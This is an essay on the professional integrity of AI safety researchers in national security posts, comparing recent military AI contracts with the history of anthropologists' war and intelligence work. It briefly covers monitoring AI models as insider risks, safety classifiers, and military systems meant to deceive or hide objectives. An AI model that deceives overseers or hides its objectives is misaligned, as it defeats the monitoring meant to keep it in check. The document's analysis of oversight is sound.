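# Professional integrity for AI safety researchers working inside national security programs

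## What kinds of national security work do AI safety researchers do?

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some, called alignment researchers, work on making a system pursue the aims its makers intend. Some safety researchers now work in or with national security programs, which are run or funded by a military, an intelligence agency or another body charged with defending the state. Professional integrity in such a post means keeping to the duties of one's profession (honesty about findings, care for those affected, openness to correction) when the employer's interests conflict with them. Anthropologists, psychologists, physicists and cryptographers faced the same problem in earlier decades.

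In the most prominent recent case, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed on February 27, 2026 to put its models on the classified networks of the Department of War, as the US government has called the Department of Defense since September 2025. According to OpenAI's account of the contract, published the next day as *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company will send engineers with security clearances to help the government, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop".

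### What OpenAI has disclosed about the role

Under the technical terms, the models run only in the cloud, never on "edge" devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone). OpenAI keeps full discretion over the "safety stack", the layers of safeguards around a model, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses). The company expects this setup to let it verify for itself that nobody crosses its three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

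The contract language that OpenAI quotes is looser than those red lines. It lets the Department use the system for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to current laws and policies, so a later policy change would not loosen it, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need edge deployment anyway.

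Surveillance is harder to settle this way. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* inferred that the government considers some domestic mass surveillance legal, in which case a promise to obey the law offers little protection. Wording that OpenAI announced on March 2 addresses part of this problem by ruling out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought on the open market. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement. But the wording still depends on intent, so it seems to leave room for surveillance that happens as a by-product of something else.

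OpenAI said the researchers will "help improve systems over time", but it did not give their names or number, or explain what they are allowed to stop or whom they report to. A person "in the loop" usually must approve a machine's action before it takes effect. Nobody could approve every query on a military network, so the phrase presumably means something weaker here, perhaps reviewing flagged samples.

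Suppose one of these researchers notices a run of queries that looks like bulk tracking of Americans. OpenAI could change a classifier to block them. People outside the program don't know whether the researcher could order that change or would have to persuade a manager who may lack permission to see the queries. The only remedy OpenAI mentions for a breach is ending the contract, which executives would decide.

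The contract might settle some of this, but in March neither OpenAI nor the government would release it (The Intercept, 2026). The outlet then sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages on the Department's AI deals. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the amendment of February 27 allows OpenAI's engineers to go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight".

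### Clearance, classification and compartments

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information, and the government can withdraw it. The US classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on the damage its release would do. Before granting a clearance, officials investigate a person's life, including debts, foreign contacts and any criminal record, and judge the results against common guidelines. Scrutiny continues after the clearance is granted. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, describes continuous vetting of the cleared workforce and monitoring of user activity on all classified government networks.

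To see a classified file, a person needs a clearance at its level and must need the information for a particular task. Some material is also kept in compartments, each with its own access list. In compartmented work, each person knows only one part of a project and not how the parts will be used, which makes it hard for researchers to judge their work by its effects. An alignment researcher might train a model to rank intercepted messages by urgency and never learn whether the ranking goes to an analyst writing a report or to an officer choosing targets.

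Clearance also gives the state power over the researcher. Even if a company pays the salary, the state can end the job by withdrawing the clearance. The rules on insiders take little account of motive. In the definitions Apollo Research collects, an insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", even while believing the act is righteous.

A lot of national security work doesn't require access to classified information. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that ChatGPT went live for unclassified work on August 31, 2026. It runs on GenAI.mil, which serves 3 million civilian and military personnel, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). A safety researcher who tunes that product affects a large part of the Department without working in a secure facility.

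### Forms of engagement

**Company staff.** OpenAI's cleared researchers are part of a wider arrangement. In July 2025 the Department signed prototype contracts, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to records The Intercept obtained, besides supplying software, the companies agreed to brief officials on how their models perform, join tabletop exercises (simulated crises that participants talk through), and provide "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers future models may bring.

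This kind of forecasting is close to what safety teams already do, except that the buyer is a military and the seller also makes the product being assessed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told the outlet that this is a conflict of interest and that the labs have so far given little evidence for their forecasts. The same staff may also have to decide how often a model should decline a user's request. A released document asks for "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI and the Department both say it is only a draft, and OpenAI says it supplies no model without safety training.

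Such posts have probably become more common. The German broadcaster DW reported that in May 2026 the Department signed agreements with seven companies to run their systems on classified networks. The Department left out Anthropic, which had insisted on contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

**Staff of government testing bodies.** Governments also hire safety researchers to test the companies' models. The US testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name is in keeping with a presidential order of September 29, 2026, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive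 branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute had an alignment researcher in a senior role early on. In 2024 the Commerce Department named Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, as the institute's head of AI safety. His job was to test frontier models for "capabilities of national security concern".

According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, in coordination with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. This work is less separate from classified work than that wording suggests. In May 2026, NIST announced testing agreements with developers, which also support work in classified environments (NIST, 2026). Developers often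 provide models with their safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see the full extent of a dangerous ability, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. NIST has also advertised for a specialist to match models' hacking skills to the tactics of real adversaries. What appears to be a copy of the same notice on a job board calls for a current TS/SCI clearance, meaning Top Secret plus access to compartmented intelligence.

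A testing body's chain of command may change after a researcher joins. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center, then replaced Burns with Chris Fall before Burns had finished onboarding, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Fall left within months. The Associated Press reported that Fall resigned, while Representative Ro Khanna (2026), in a letter to the Commerce Department, cited public reporting that the White House had ousted both directors.

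In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cybersecurity chiefs. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that by November 8 the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had been asked to have its officials report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials will now soften findings to suit the industry. Others expect that closeness to the president could bring more prominence, and perhaps more money, to the center, which has $10 million a year.

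The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times that budget and presents its closeness to political power as a reason to join. Its 2026 notice for a post in model transparency, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, describes the institute as "in the heart of the UK government" with direct lines to the prime minister's office. Other British posts involve more secret work. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, requires candidates for one job in adversarial AI research to be eligible for Developed Vetting, the country's most thorough level of security clearance.

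**Laboratory staff.** Some researchers work at laboratories that the government funds for defense purposes, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts. The laboratory and MIT's main campus take part in the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, a program with the Department of the Air Force that has launched more than 20 projects since 2019 and involved more than 150 faculty, researchers and students. Every project team includes Air Force personnel, who act as liaisons to the Department of War. Much of the output is open, and the program keeps a public list of its publications. The projects listed on its Air Force site include one on explainable AI and "Transparent Value Alignment" and another on large models for decisions in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

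Policy institutes offer similar posts. RAND, for example, advertised for an *AI Evaluations Research Scientist* to test AI capabilities at its Washington office, and listed the security clearance level as Secret.

**Holders of defense grants.** A researcher can also take military money for a single project while keeping an ordinary job. The smallest example so far may be AICRAFT, a 2026 project funded by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, and run by AE Studio, a software company. AE Studio guessed that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, so it offered six places. Each researcher would submit one testable idea in a 500-word abstract and spend about two hours a week for two weeks directing a team of professional engineers, who would put in more than 60 hours. The researcher would receive a report of the results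 and a $1,000 stipend, roughly $250 an hour. AE Studio would judge the applications and recommend the most promising pilots to DARPA for a three-month extension.

Applications closed on March 27, 2026, a month after OpenAI's agreement. The project falls under budget category 6.1, the Pentagon's code for basic science, so participants would not be building a weapon or any other fielded system. But AE Studio hoped that a successful pilot could lead to far more government spending on alignment. It reasoned that armed forces cannot field a system that hides its objectives or behaves unpredictably in new conditions.

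One critic immediately objected to the offer, comparing it to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference and arguing that an AI aligned with a military is dangerous by design. A defender replied that the Department will build such systems whether or not alignment researchers help, and will build them worse without their help. The personal stakes of a four-hour commitment are low, and the two sides were mainly arguing about whether the field should form a relationship with the Department at all.

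**Outside advisers** hold no post in the program and often work without pay. Apollo Research published its memorandum to persuade the US government to treat AI models on sensitive networks as it treats cleared employees, by testing them under hostile conditions before granting access, monitoring them continuously, and withdrawing access when they misbehave. Outside advisers remain free to publish and to criticize, but they usually cannot see the systems they are advising on. The Department also plans a more formal channel for advice, a working group with leaders of the AI labs and cloud providers, which OpenAI has said it will join.

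### Integrity under pressure, and the older sciences

Whether researchers work under these arrangements does not by itself show whether they have integrity. Their integrity is tested when a professional duty conflicts with the employer's interests. An evaluator may find a serious fault a week before a launch. A company researcher may worry about the people a system watches or targets, who are not the company's customers. A laboratory scientist may want colleagues elsewhere to check a result that only a dozen people have permission to read. The Department wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted in CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A researcher whose job is to point out imperfect alignment should expect friction with an employer who holds that view.

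The AI cases are too recent to show how such friction ends. OpenAI's agreement is less than a year old, and outsiders can't tell whether its researchers in the loop have stopped anything. The older sciences have had time for investigations, resignations, declassified files and changes to professional codes. Scientists in those fields also faced similar choices about whether to accept the money, what to sign and whom to tell.

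The main difference is that anthropologists in war zones studied people, while alignment researchers mostly study and shape systems that others then use on people. Soldiers could use an anthropologist's notes to find a particular village or man. Alignment researchers may never meet anyone their work affects, and a single change to a model can reach every place where the military runs it. In this respect, they are more like physicists and cryptographers, who also made things for others to use.

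The difference also affects what counts as doing the job well. CNAS, a Washington think tank, makes a strong case that armed forces need alignment research. For example, a targeting system that has learned the wrong objective will get better at finding the wrong targets as it becomes more capable. But CNAS also notes that national security work requires systems that keep secrets, deceive and support the use of force when authorized, without doing so in other settings. An alignment researcher who succeeds at this makes the system follow its commanders' orders more reliably, but whether that is better for the people it is used against depends on the orders.

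## What happened to anthropologists in war and intelligence work before 2001?

American anthropologists have worked for their country's armed forces and spy agencies since at least the First World War. Their main professional body, the American Anthropological Association (AAA), has approved of that work in some wars and condemned it in others. In the *Final Report* of an AAA commission, Peacock, Albro and colleagues (2007) noted that the Second World War, a "good" war, drew anthropologists into patriotic service, while Vietnam, a "bad" one, led the profession to condemn such service. Writing while the Army was placing social scientists with combat units through its Human Terrain System, they argued that judgments about ethical conduct must not depend on whether anthropologists like current policy.

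### Franz Boas and the archaeologist spies

In 1917 the US Office of Naval Intelligence wanted to know whether German submarines had bases along the coasts of Mexico and Central America, where archaeologists had an excuse to travel. Sylvanus Morley, a scholar of the Maya, organized a network of agents and recruited colleagues into it. David Browman's *Spying by American Archaeologists in World War I* (2011) lists nine agents who used archaeological research as cover. Their institutions knew, and the Carnegie Institution of Washington topped up Morley's naval pay to match his usual salary.

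The cover depended on the trust of local scientists. Two of the agents, J. Alden Mason and William Mechling, asked Mexico for permits to collect for a Chicago museum. When Mechling was jailed, Mason got him out with the help of Manuel Gamio, a Mexican archaeologist who believed they were working for American museums. Gamio wrote about the arrest to his former teacher, Franz Boas. Boas made inquiries and told Gamio that the two men were government agents.

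Boas taught at Columbia University, had helped found the AAA, and was probably the best-known anthropologist in the country. On December 20, 1919, the magazine The Nation published his letter "Scientists as Spies". In it, he accused at least four unnamed men of presenting themselves to foreign governments as researchers while working as spies. He wrote that anyone who did this gave up the right to be called a scientist. He also predicted that every nation would now distrust honest visiting researchers.

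Ten days later the AAA's governing council voted 20 to 10 to censure Boas. It took no action against the spies. Three of the council members who voted for the censure, Morley, Samuel Lothrop and Herbert Spinden, were naval agents. Members complained that Boas's letter put fieldworkers everywhere at risk by exposing the spies among them, but Boas thought the spies had created the danger. He also lost his place on the National Research Council, which was becoming an important source of money for the field.

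The council had other reasons to dislike Boas. He was a German-born Jew who had openly sympathized with Germany during the war, and he was fighting rivals in Washington and at Harvard for control of the profession. Browman adds that Boas had known about the spying since 1917 and had complained to a Mexican official then, so the letter may have been part of that fight. Leslie Spier, who attended the meeting and voted against the censure, traced the protest instead to Boas's belief that science should not serve national interests. He gave this account in a 1951 letter that the anthropologist David Price (2001) reproduced in *The Shameful Business*. Spier also thought that many who voted for the censure were just expressing the patriotism of the day. Both accounts of the motives may be right, but Boas's charge was true, and the council showed little interest in whether it was.

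Lothrop spied again in World War II. *Anthropologists as Spies*, Price's 2000 article in The Nation, uses FBI files to describe how Lothrop monitored trade and politics in Peru from December 1940 while pretending to do archaeology. By August 1941 he worried that people would ask why an archaeologist spent most of his time in towns. A Rockefeller Foundation program that paid for twenty archaeologists across Latin America gave him some protection, because he could pass as their contact with the government. His cover therefore depended on colleagues who really were digging, and they might have come under suspicion if it had failed. Price thinks the censure taught Lothrop and others that such spying was acceptable. That is hard to prove, though the AAA had given them no reason to think otherwise.

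In December 2004, 85 years after the American Anthropological Association censured Franz Boas, members at its annual meeting voted 59 to 0 to withdraw the censure, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Anthropologists Act to Revoke 1919 Censure of Franz Boas* (2004). Too few attended to make the vote binding. The full membership then approved the resolution overwhelmingly by ballot, Inside Higher Ed reported. The adopted text, published as the association's *Uncensoring Franz Boas* (2005), "entirely repudiates" the 1919 motion.

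### Service in the Second World War

Boas had objected to scientists who lied about what they were doing, but most anthropologists who served in the Second World War had no need to. About half of the profession contributed, including Margaret Mead and Ruth Benedict. The government wanted people who could teach languages, write pocket guides for soldiers, and explain how enemy societies worked and where they were weak. In *Anthropological Intelligence* (2008), Price follows this work through dozens of agencies and examines how the AAA helped bring it about.

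Anthropologists found the Allied cause easy to support because Nazi doctrine contradicted their discipline's belief in human equality and the Nazis had turned German anthropology into a tool of the regime. War work also let them show that their subject was useful. But general approval of the war led people to accept some work that looks much worse today.

In 1942 the U.S. government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, to leave the West Coast. It held them in ten camps under a new agency, the War Relocation Authority. The Indian Service ran the camp at Poston, Arizona, under the Authority's general policies. The Navy lent the Service one of its medical officers, Alexander Leighton, a psychiatrist and anthropologist. His team studied the residents and advised the administrators. At first, no other camp had social scientists attached to its management.

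That advice may have made Poston more bearable. It also helped officials run a camp that should not have existed, and the people being studied were not free to leave. Leighton then moved to the Office of War Information, the government's propaganda agency, to head its Foreign Morale Analysis Division. Analysts there studied Japanese culture from a distance, using written sources and interviews with Japanese people in the United States. Leighton came away doubting how much officials let research change their minds.

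Few anthropologists objected during the war. Laura Thompson, who had advised Leighton's team at Poston, did object, worrying that her colleagues were becoming "technicians for hire to the highest bidder".

Cooperation continued into peacetime. In the early 1950s the AAA's executive board made a secret agreement with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), according to Price's article in The Nation. The CIA supplied staff and computers to compile a directory of members, with their languages and the regions they knew, and kept a copy for its own purposes. The directory included members who had never considered working for an intelligence agency.

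### Project Camelot

By the early 1960s the US military wanted to know why people in poor countries joined rebellions. In 1964 the Army began planning Project Camelot through the Special Operations Research Office, a research center at American University in Washington. The project was meant to build a model of whole societies that could predict social change in developing countries and help the Army influence it. The planners expected to spend up to $6 million over three or four years, a huge sum for social science at the time.

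Camelot was unclassified, and its planners recruited openly among American academics. But in 1965 a consultant to the project approached scholars in Chile without telling them that the Army was paying. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist teaching there, had seen an invitation that made the sponsor clear, and he alerted his Chilean colleagues. The Chilean press and legislature took up the matter, and the US ambassador, who had not known about the project, complained to Washington. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara canceled Camelot in July 1965, before the main research had begun.

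Camelot also hurt scholars who had nothing to do with it. In a 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books, the anthropologists Eric Wolf and Joseph Jorgensen wrote that it had badly damaged the credibility of North American social science throughout Latin America. They described a similar case in India, where the effect on others is clearer. In 1968 the Indian parliament learned that the US Defense Department was funding a University of California project on the Himalayan border. India stopped the project and later refused to approve any other research projects funded by the US government, except those of individual researchers. A team with a purely civilian grant from Washington could thus lose access because of a contract that other people had signed, which is close to what Boas had predicted in 1919.

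If the consultant had disclosed the Army's role, the Chilean scholars would not have been deceived, but they might still have objected to a foreign army's plan to influence social change in countries like theirs. Open defense grants for AI safety research, such as the Pentagon's funding of the AICRAFT project, raise a similar problem. Nobody is deceived about the funder, but foreign colleagues may still draw conclusions about the whole field.

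The AAA condemned Camelot and asked Ralph Beals, one of its former presidents, to spend a year preparing a report on research ethics. The report appeared in January 1967, and that autumn the association's fellows (its senior members) adopted a statement of principles based on it. The association then set up an ethics committee, though the executive board had not yet decided what the committee could do.

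### The Thailand affair

On March 30, 1970, an antiwar group called the Student Mobilization Committee gave the ethics committee's chairman, Wolf, and one of its members, Jorgensen, a stack of photocopies about two inches thick. A research assistant had taken the originals from a California professor's files, copied them and put them back. The papers were about the use of social scientists against a communist insurgency in Thailand.

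They included minutes of a 1967 summer meeting at which officials and academics discussed what social science could offer. When someone asked an official whether he wanted "dialogue and indices", he replied, "I want tools." They also included a proposal from the American Institutes for Research, a Pittsburgh contractor, to measure which economic and social programs made villagers less likely to support the rebels. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, paid more than $1 million for the study. The proposal treated villagers' loyalty as a response to stimuli. Its example of how circumstances change the effect of a stimulus was that one could strengthen an offer of food in return for services "by burning the crops".

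Other papers came from an academic council that advised the US aid mission in Thailand through a contract with the University of California. The council gave top priority to village security, mainly through support for the Thai police. Wolf and Jorgensen also had material from a research meeting in northern Thailand, including a sample data card with spaces for a hill village's map coordinates, the names of its headmen and other influential people, and the weapons on hand. Anthropologists normally conceal such details to protect the people who talk to them.

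Wolf and Jorgensen wrote at once that the papers contradicted the AAA's resolutions against secret research, and Wolf asked four of the anthropologists named in them for an explanation. On April 2 the students published excerpts, with names. The AAA's executive board unanimously rebuked Wolf and Jorgensen for exceeding their committee's authority, and both resigned from the committee.

George Foster, then the AAA's president, defended the rebuke in The New York Review of Books in April 1971. The board had told the committee only to propose what its own role should be. Wolf had promised members that it would not take sides in disputes, yet he and Jorgensen passed judgment on stolen papers the day they received them and asked the accused for their side afterward. Foster was right about the procedure. But two board members wrote that the board had not studied the documents carefully enough to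 say whether they contained significant evidence. As in 1919, the association reprimanded the accusers without settling whether the accusation was true.

The accusers also made mistakes this time. Peter Hinton, an Australian anthropologist who had advised Thailand's Tribal Research Center, said the center had turned the Pentagon's research agency away several times and circulated its own field reports freely. Wolf and Jorgensen had praised an unnamed "lone dissenter" for withholding his data. When Hinton doubted that this man existed, they named him as Delmos Jones. In July 1971 Jones wrote in The New York Review of Books that he hardly recognized himself in their description, because he had published his data like everyone else. Wolf and Jorgensen apologized to him.

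Jones thought that all the researchers who had described the hill peoples had helped the Thai government control them, intentionally or not. Hinton argued in defense that the work was unclassified and that insurgents could have used it too. Wolf and Jorgensen replied that villagers could hardly use such findings as easily as officials could. Jones had concluded that one way to protect a people in political danger was not to publish about them.

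The AAA appointed a committee under Margaret Mead to investigate, and it found that the accused anthropologists had done nothing wrong. At the 1971 annual meeting, after a bitter debate, the members voted to reject the committee's report, though they did not find anyone guilty. The historian Eric Wakin later described the vote as a revolt of younger anthropologists against the values of their elders. Mead, who had worked for the government in the Second World War, was among the most prominent of those elders.

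### The 1971 Principles and the problem of the good war

The AAA adopted its Principles of Professional Responsibility in the same year. Under the Principles, anthropologists' paramount duty was to the people they studied, whose interests came first if they conflicted with a sponsor's. Members were also supposed to agree to "no secret research, no secret reports or debriefings of any kind", wording that the AAA dropped in the 1980s.

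The arguments of the previous six years shaped both rules. After Camelot, anthropologists had reason to fear that one hidden sponsor could get all researchers shut out of a region. The Thai data card showed how ordinary field notes could help a government find particular people. The Principles made no exception for wars that anthropologists supported, which met a demand the commission would make 36 years later.

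The Dutch anthropologist A. J. F. Köbben did not think this was possible. He had lived under German occupation and was grateful to the American colleagues who had helped to defeat Germany and Japan. In a letter printed alongside Foster's, he argued that whether war research is shameful depends on the kind of research and the kind of war. He repeated a colleague's remark that some radicals who condemned all counterinsurgency research would gladly help Cuba to prevent an uprising organized from North America. He concluded that opposing such research was a political decision, and that anthropologists should not present it as a rule of their profession.

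Wolf and Jorgensen answered that resistance to the Nazis was not comparable to strengthening the Thai government's hold on its border regions. In saying so they largely conceded Köbben's point, since their answer rests on a judgment about the two conflicts. Elsewhere in their reply they made a better argument, asking what right social scientists have to collect information from powerless people and pass it to powerful ones, for purposes that neither the scientists nor their informants control.

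This question also matters in a just war. Price told The Chronicle of Higher Education about an anthropologist who did fieldwork in Japan in the 1920s and later explained Japanese society to US military planners. The war against Japan may have been just, Price said, but the families who had welcomed this man into their homes had not agreed to help anyone kill them more efficiently. Poston is another example, because the people in the camp had done nothing to deserve imprisonment, and the justice of the war did not change that.

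So the commission's warning holds for duties to particular people, such as keeping an informant's confidences. It is much less useful for deciding whether to take part at all. An anthropologist who wrote a phrasebook for the Army in 1943 betrayed nobody, and the value of that work depended largely on what the Army was fighting for. Hardly anyone believes that service against Hitler and service in Thailand were the same choice, but ignoring the purpose of a war means treating them that way.

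Alignment researchers usually have no informants to betray, so their decision depends more on what they think of the sponsor's aims. Anthropologists were least consistent in how they judged a sponsor's aims.

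## What happened in the Army's Human Terrain System?

The Army ran the Human Terrain System in Iraq and Afghanistan from 2007 to 2014. "Human terrain" was the Army's term for the people who live where its soldiers fight. The program's researchers worked beside soldiers in wartime and did not hide their employer, unlike the archaeologists whom Boas accused in 1919.

People arguing about the program conflated three questions: whether the work was ethical, whether it was good research, and whether it did any good. Most critics answered no to all three and most defenders answered yes, but the answers can differ. A program can reduce violence and still wrong the people it studies, and careful fieldwork can help an army do something it should not do.

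### From a proposal to 31 teams

In 2005 Montgomery McFate, who trained as an anthropologist, and Andrea Jackson proposed a Pentagon office for "operational cultural knowledge". American troops in Iraq knew little about the society they were trying to control, and McFate believed that better knowledge would save lives. She blamed her own discipline too, writing in an article that Time quoted in 2009 that anthropology had become "hermetically sealed within its ivory tower" since Vietnam.

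The Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, turned the idea into a design. In *The Human Terrain System*, Kipp and colleagues (2006) presented it as a remedy for commanders' ignorance of local culture. They called it "a CORDS for the 21st century", meaning it as praise, after a Vietnam-era program for winning villagers' loyalty. Critics remembered that CORDS had operated alongside the Phoenix Program, which used information about the local population to find supporters of the communist insurgency and capture or assassinate them.

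The program's first $20 million came from the Pentagon organization that worked against roadside bombs. The money paid for a trial of five teams, three in Iraq and two in Afghanistan, according to a 2011 Human Terrain System briefing. The first team joined a brigade of about 3,000 soldiers in Khost, Afghanistan, on February 7, 2007, according to Sims's *The Human Terrain System*, a 2015 study for the Army War College.

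McFate and Steve Fondacaro, the retired colonel who managed the program, had planned to run the trial for two years. In April 2007, before the teams for Iraq had arrived, the US command for the region asked for 26 teams, one for every brigade. Defense Secretary Robert Gates approved a $40 million expansion that September, which McFate and Fondacaro later called a "catastrophic success".

The program eventually had 31 teams and cost as much as $800 million over seven years, according to Brian Price's *Human Terrain at the Crossroads* (2017). CounterPunch's *Remaking the Human Terrain* (2015) put the cost at $726 million. (Brian Price, a historian, is a different person from David Price, the anthropologist who became one of the program's main critics.)

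### How a team worked

A serving or retired officer usually led each team of five to nine people. One or two social scientists designed the research, and several analysts, ideally people who knew the area, gathered much of the information. A research manager handled the data and its classification, and connected the team's work to the brigade's own intelligence collection.

The work usually began with something the commander or brigade staff wanted to know, such as why young men in one district kept joining the insurgents. The social scientist turned this into a research question, judged whether a team could answer it given the conditions, and chose a method, often interviews or a survey. Privacy SOS, a website about surveillance, published a list of these duties. Team members then went out with soldiers and talked to residents. Some team members wore uniforms and carried weapons.

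Back at the base, the team entered its findings into mapping software that could show where social groups lived and how local leaders were connected. A research center in the United States could add background from public and classified sources. The team then briefed the commander, whose staff used the findings to plan operations. The data also went into a larger archive that other government agencies could consult, so the team no longer controlled who read it.

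The program's best publicity came from an early case in Paktia Province, Afghanistan. During a 2007 operation against the Taliban, the team's anthropologist, Tracy St. Benoit, noticed an unusual number of poor widows in the area. Their sons were under pressure to support the family, and the insurgents paid well. US officers responded with job training for the widows. St. Benoit also interpreted the beheading of a tribal elder as an attempt to split the Zadran, one of the region's most powerful tribes, so officials focused on keeping the tribe united.

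Other advice was more ordinary. World Politics Review's *Human Terrain Teams* reported that commanders at an outpost north of Baghdad made three short articles by a California anthropology professor required reading for platoon and squad leaders. Some of what team members learned required no method. Sims describes Ryan Evans, a team member in Helmand in 2011, crossing a wheat field with a British patrol to avoid mined footpaths. An Afghan man sitting nearby shouted that the soldiers had wanted farmers to grow wheat instead of opium poppies and were now trampling it.

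### Recruitment, pay and deaths

The expansion gave managers little time to find people who could do this. Green (2015), in *Turnaround*, describes hiring standards that ranged "from minimal to nonexistent" and says many new employees were never interviewed. Clifton Green had been a human resources manager in the program and was defending its later record, which makes this admission somewhat more credible. One critic of BAE Systems, the main contractor, said it supplied "warm bodies".

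Recruits trained for about four and a half months, mostly at Fort Leavenworth. By December 2009 the program had 27 teams and 417 employees, of whom 49 had doctorates, according to Circling the Lion's Den (2009), a blog that summarized an AAA report. Ben Wintersteen, a trainee with a master's degree in anthropology, told Time that a class of about 50 had included about 13 social scientists. In 2010 the Center for Naval Analyses, which Congress had asked to assess the program, found very few anthropologists in it. The public dispute over what anthropologists may do therefore concerned a small part of the staff, and the AAA's code did not bind the rest.

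Money also caused problems. Employees regularly claimed more than 12 hours of work a day, seven days a week, and Green writes that some padded their timecards while doing little. In 2009 the Army converted the team members from contractors to government employees so that those in Iraq would not fall under Iraqi law. More than a third of the deployed staff quit. Army investigators also found some evidence of sexual harassment.

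Three of the program's social scientists died. In May 2008 a roadside bomb in Khost killed two soldiers and Michael Bhatia, a member of the first team. The next month a bomb in a district council building in Sadr City, Baghdad, killed Nicole Suveges and 11 others. In November 2008 Paula Loyd was surveying an Afghan village with an Army platoon when a man named Abdul Salam threw fuel over her and set it alight. She died in January 2009. Soldiers and Don Ayala, another member of the program, caught Salam as he fled. About ten minutes later, after hearing how badly Loyd was hurt, Ayala shot the captive in the head. He pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter and received five years' probation.

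### Was it ethical?

The AAA's Executive Board responded to the program on October 31, 2007, before most of the teams existed. The statement by the American Anthropological Association (2007) raised five objections:

1. Anthropologists working as military contractors in a war cannot always make clear who they are and what they are doing.
2. Their duties to the unit that employs them may conflict with their duty not to harm the people they study.
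3. People in a war zone cannot easily refuse to talk to them, so consent may not be voluntary.
4. Commanders could use what the anthropologists learn to select people as targets.
5. The program identifies anthropology with the US military, which may endanger anthropologists who have nothing to do with it, and the people they study.

The Board concluded that anthropologists in the program would probably violate the association's code of ethics. It called the program "an unacceptable application of anthropological expertise".

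Much of this came from the AAA's Commission on the Engagement of Anthropology with the US Security and Intelligence Communities, which the Board had set up in 2005. Four days after the Board's statement, the commission published its memoranda to the Board in the report by Peacock and colleagues. The memoranda contain the first four objections almost as the Board later stated them. Their fifth objection was that team members could not publish their results because their work depended on classified troop movements. The Board replaced this objection with one about the danger to other anthropologists.

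The Board also added a sentence describing the war in Iraq as "widely recognized as a denial of human rights", although the commission had advised it to keep to the specific ethical problems. The Board's five objections don't need the sentence, since each would also apply to a team in a war that every anthropologist supported. The sentence made it easier for defenders of the program to say that the AAA was really objecting to the war.

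#### The commission's wider position

The commission neither opposed work for military and intelligence bodies in general nor encouraged anthropologists to seek it. It thought engagement could sometimes be better than "detachment or opposition", but that the profession should repudiate any engagement that broke its code. It distinguished between advising based on published research, teaching soldiers about a culture before they deploy, and collecting information on a battlefield. It considered the last among the riskiest things an anthropologist could do.

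Two of its eight members worked for national security organizations: Laura McNamara at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of nuclear weapons, and Kerry Fosher at the Marine Corps Intelligence Activity. David Price, a critic of anthropologists' work for the military, was also a member. Because people with national security jobs helped write the case against the Human Terrain System, it is hard to attribute that case to hostility toward the military.

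David Price also helped found the Network of Concerned Anthropologists in 2007, with Roberto González and Hugh Gusterson. The network asked colleagues to pledge not to take part in counterinsurgency, though the pledge allowed some other work for the state. In 2010 more than 700 anthropologists signed the network's statement asking Congress to stop supporting the program. The statement called the program unethical, dangerous and wasteful, and said there was no evidence that it worked. Combining these objections may have been good politics, but it tied the ethical objection to a factual claim that later evidence could weaken.

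#### The 2009 finding

The Board acknowledged that the 2007 statement had an obvious weakness because nobody at the AAA had studied the program systematically. In December 2008 the Board asked the commission to do so. Its new chair, Robert Albro, told ASIS International for *Anthropology and the Army* (2010) that the commission had interviewed dozens of current and former participants.

In December 2009, the commission reported that the program was trying to be a research organization, a source of intelligence and a tool of counterinsurgency at once, and that these aims might be irreconcilable. Team members could not reliably control the information they collected, and the military would quite probably use it as intelligence. The commission also found it odd that no review board supervised the work, as federal rules require for research on people. It concluded that when military missions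 set the conditions for the research, including the lack of outside review and the possible coercion of those interviewed, the work "can no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology".

This judgment is about a profession, so someone could accept it and still think the Army should send trained observers to talk to villagers, as long as the observers did not call themselves anthropologists. In 2007 the commission had suggested asking the military to stop using the word "anthropology" for such work. Changing the name would protect other anthropologists but not the villagers, who would still be answering questions in front of armed men.

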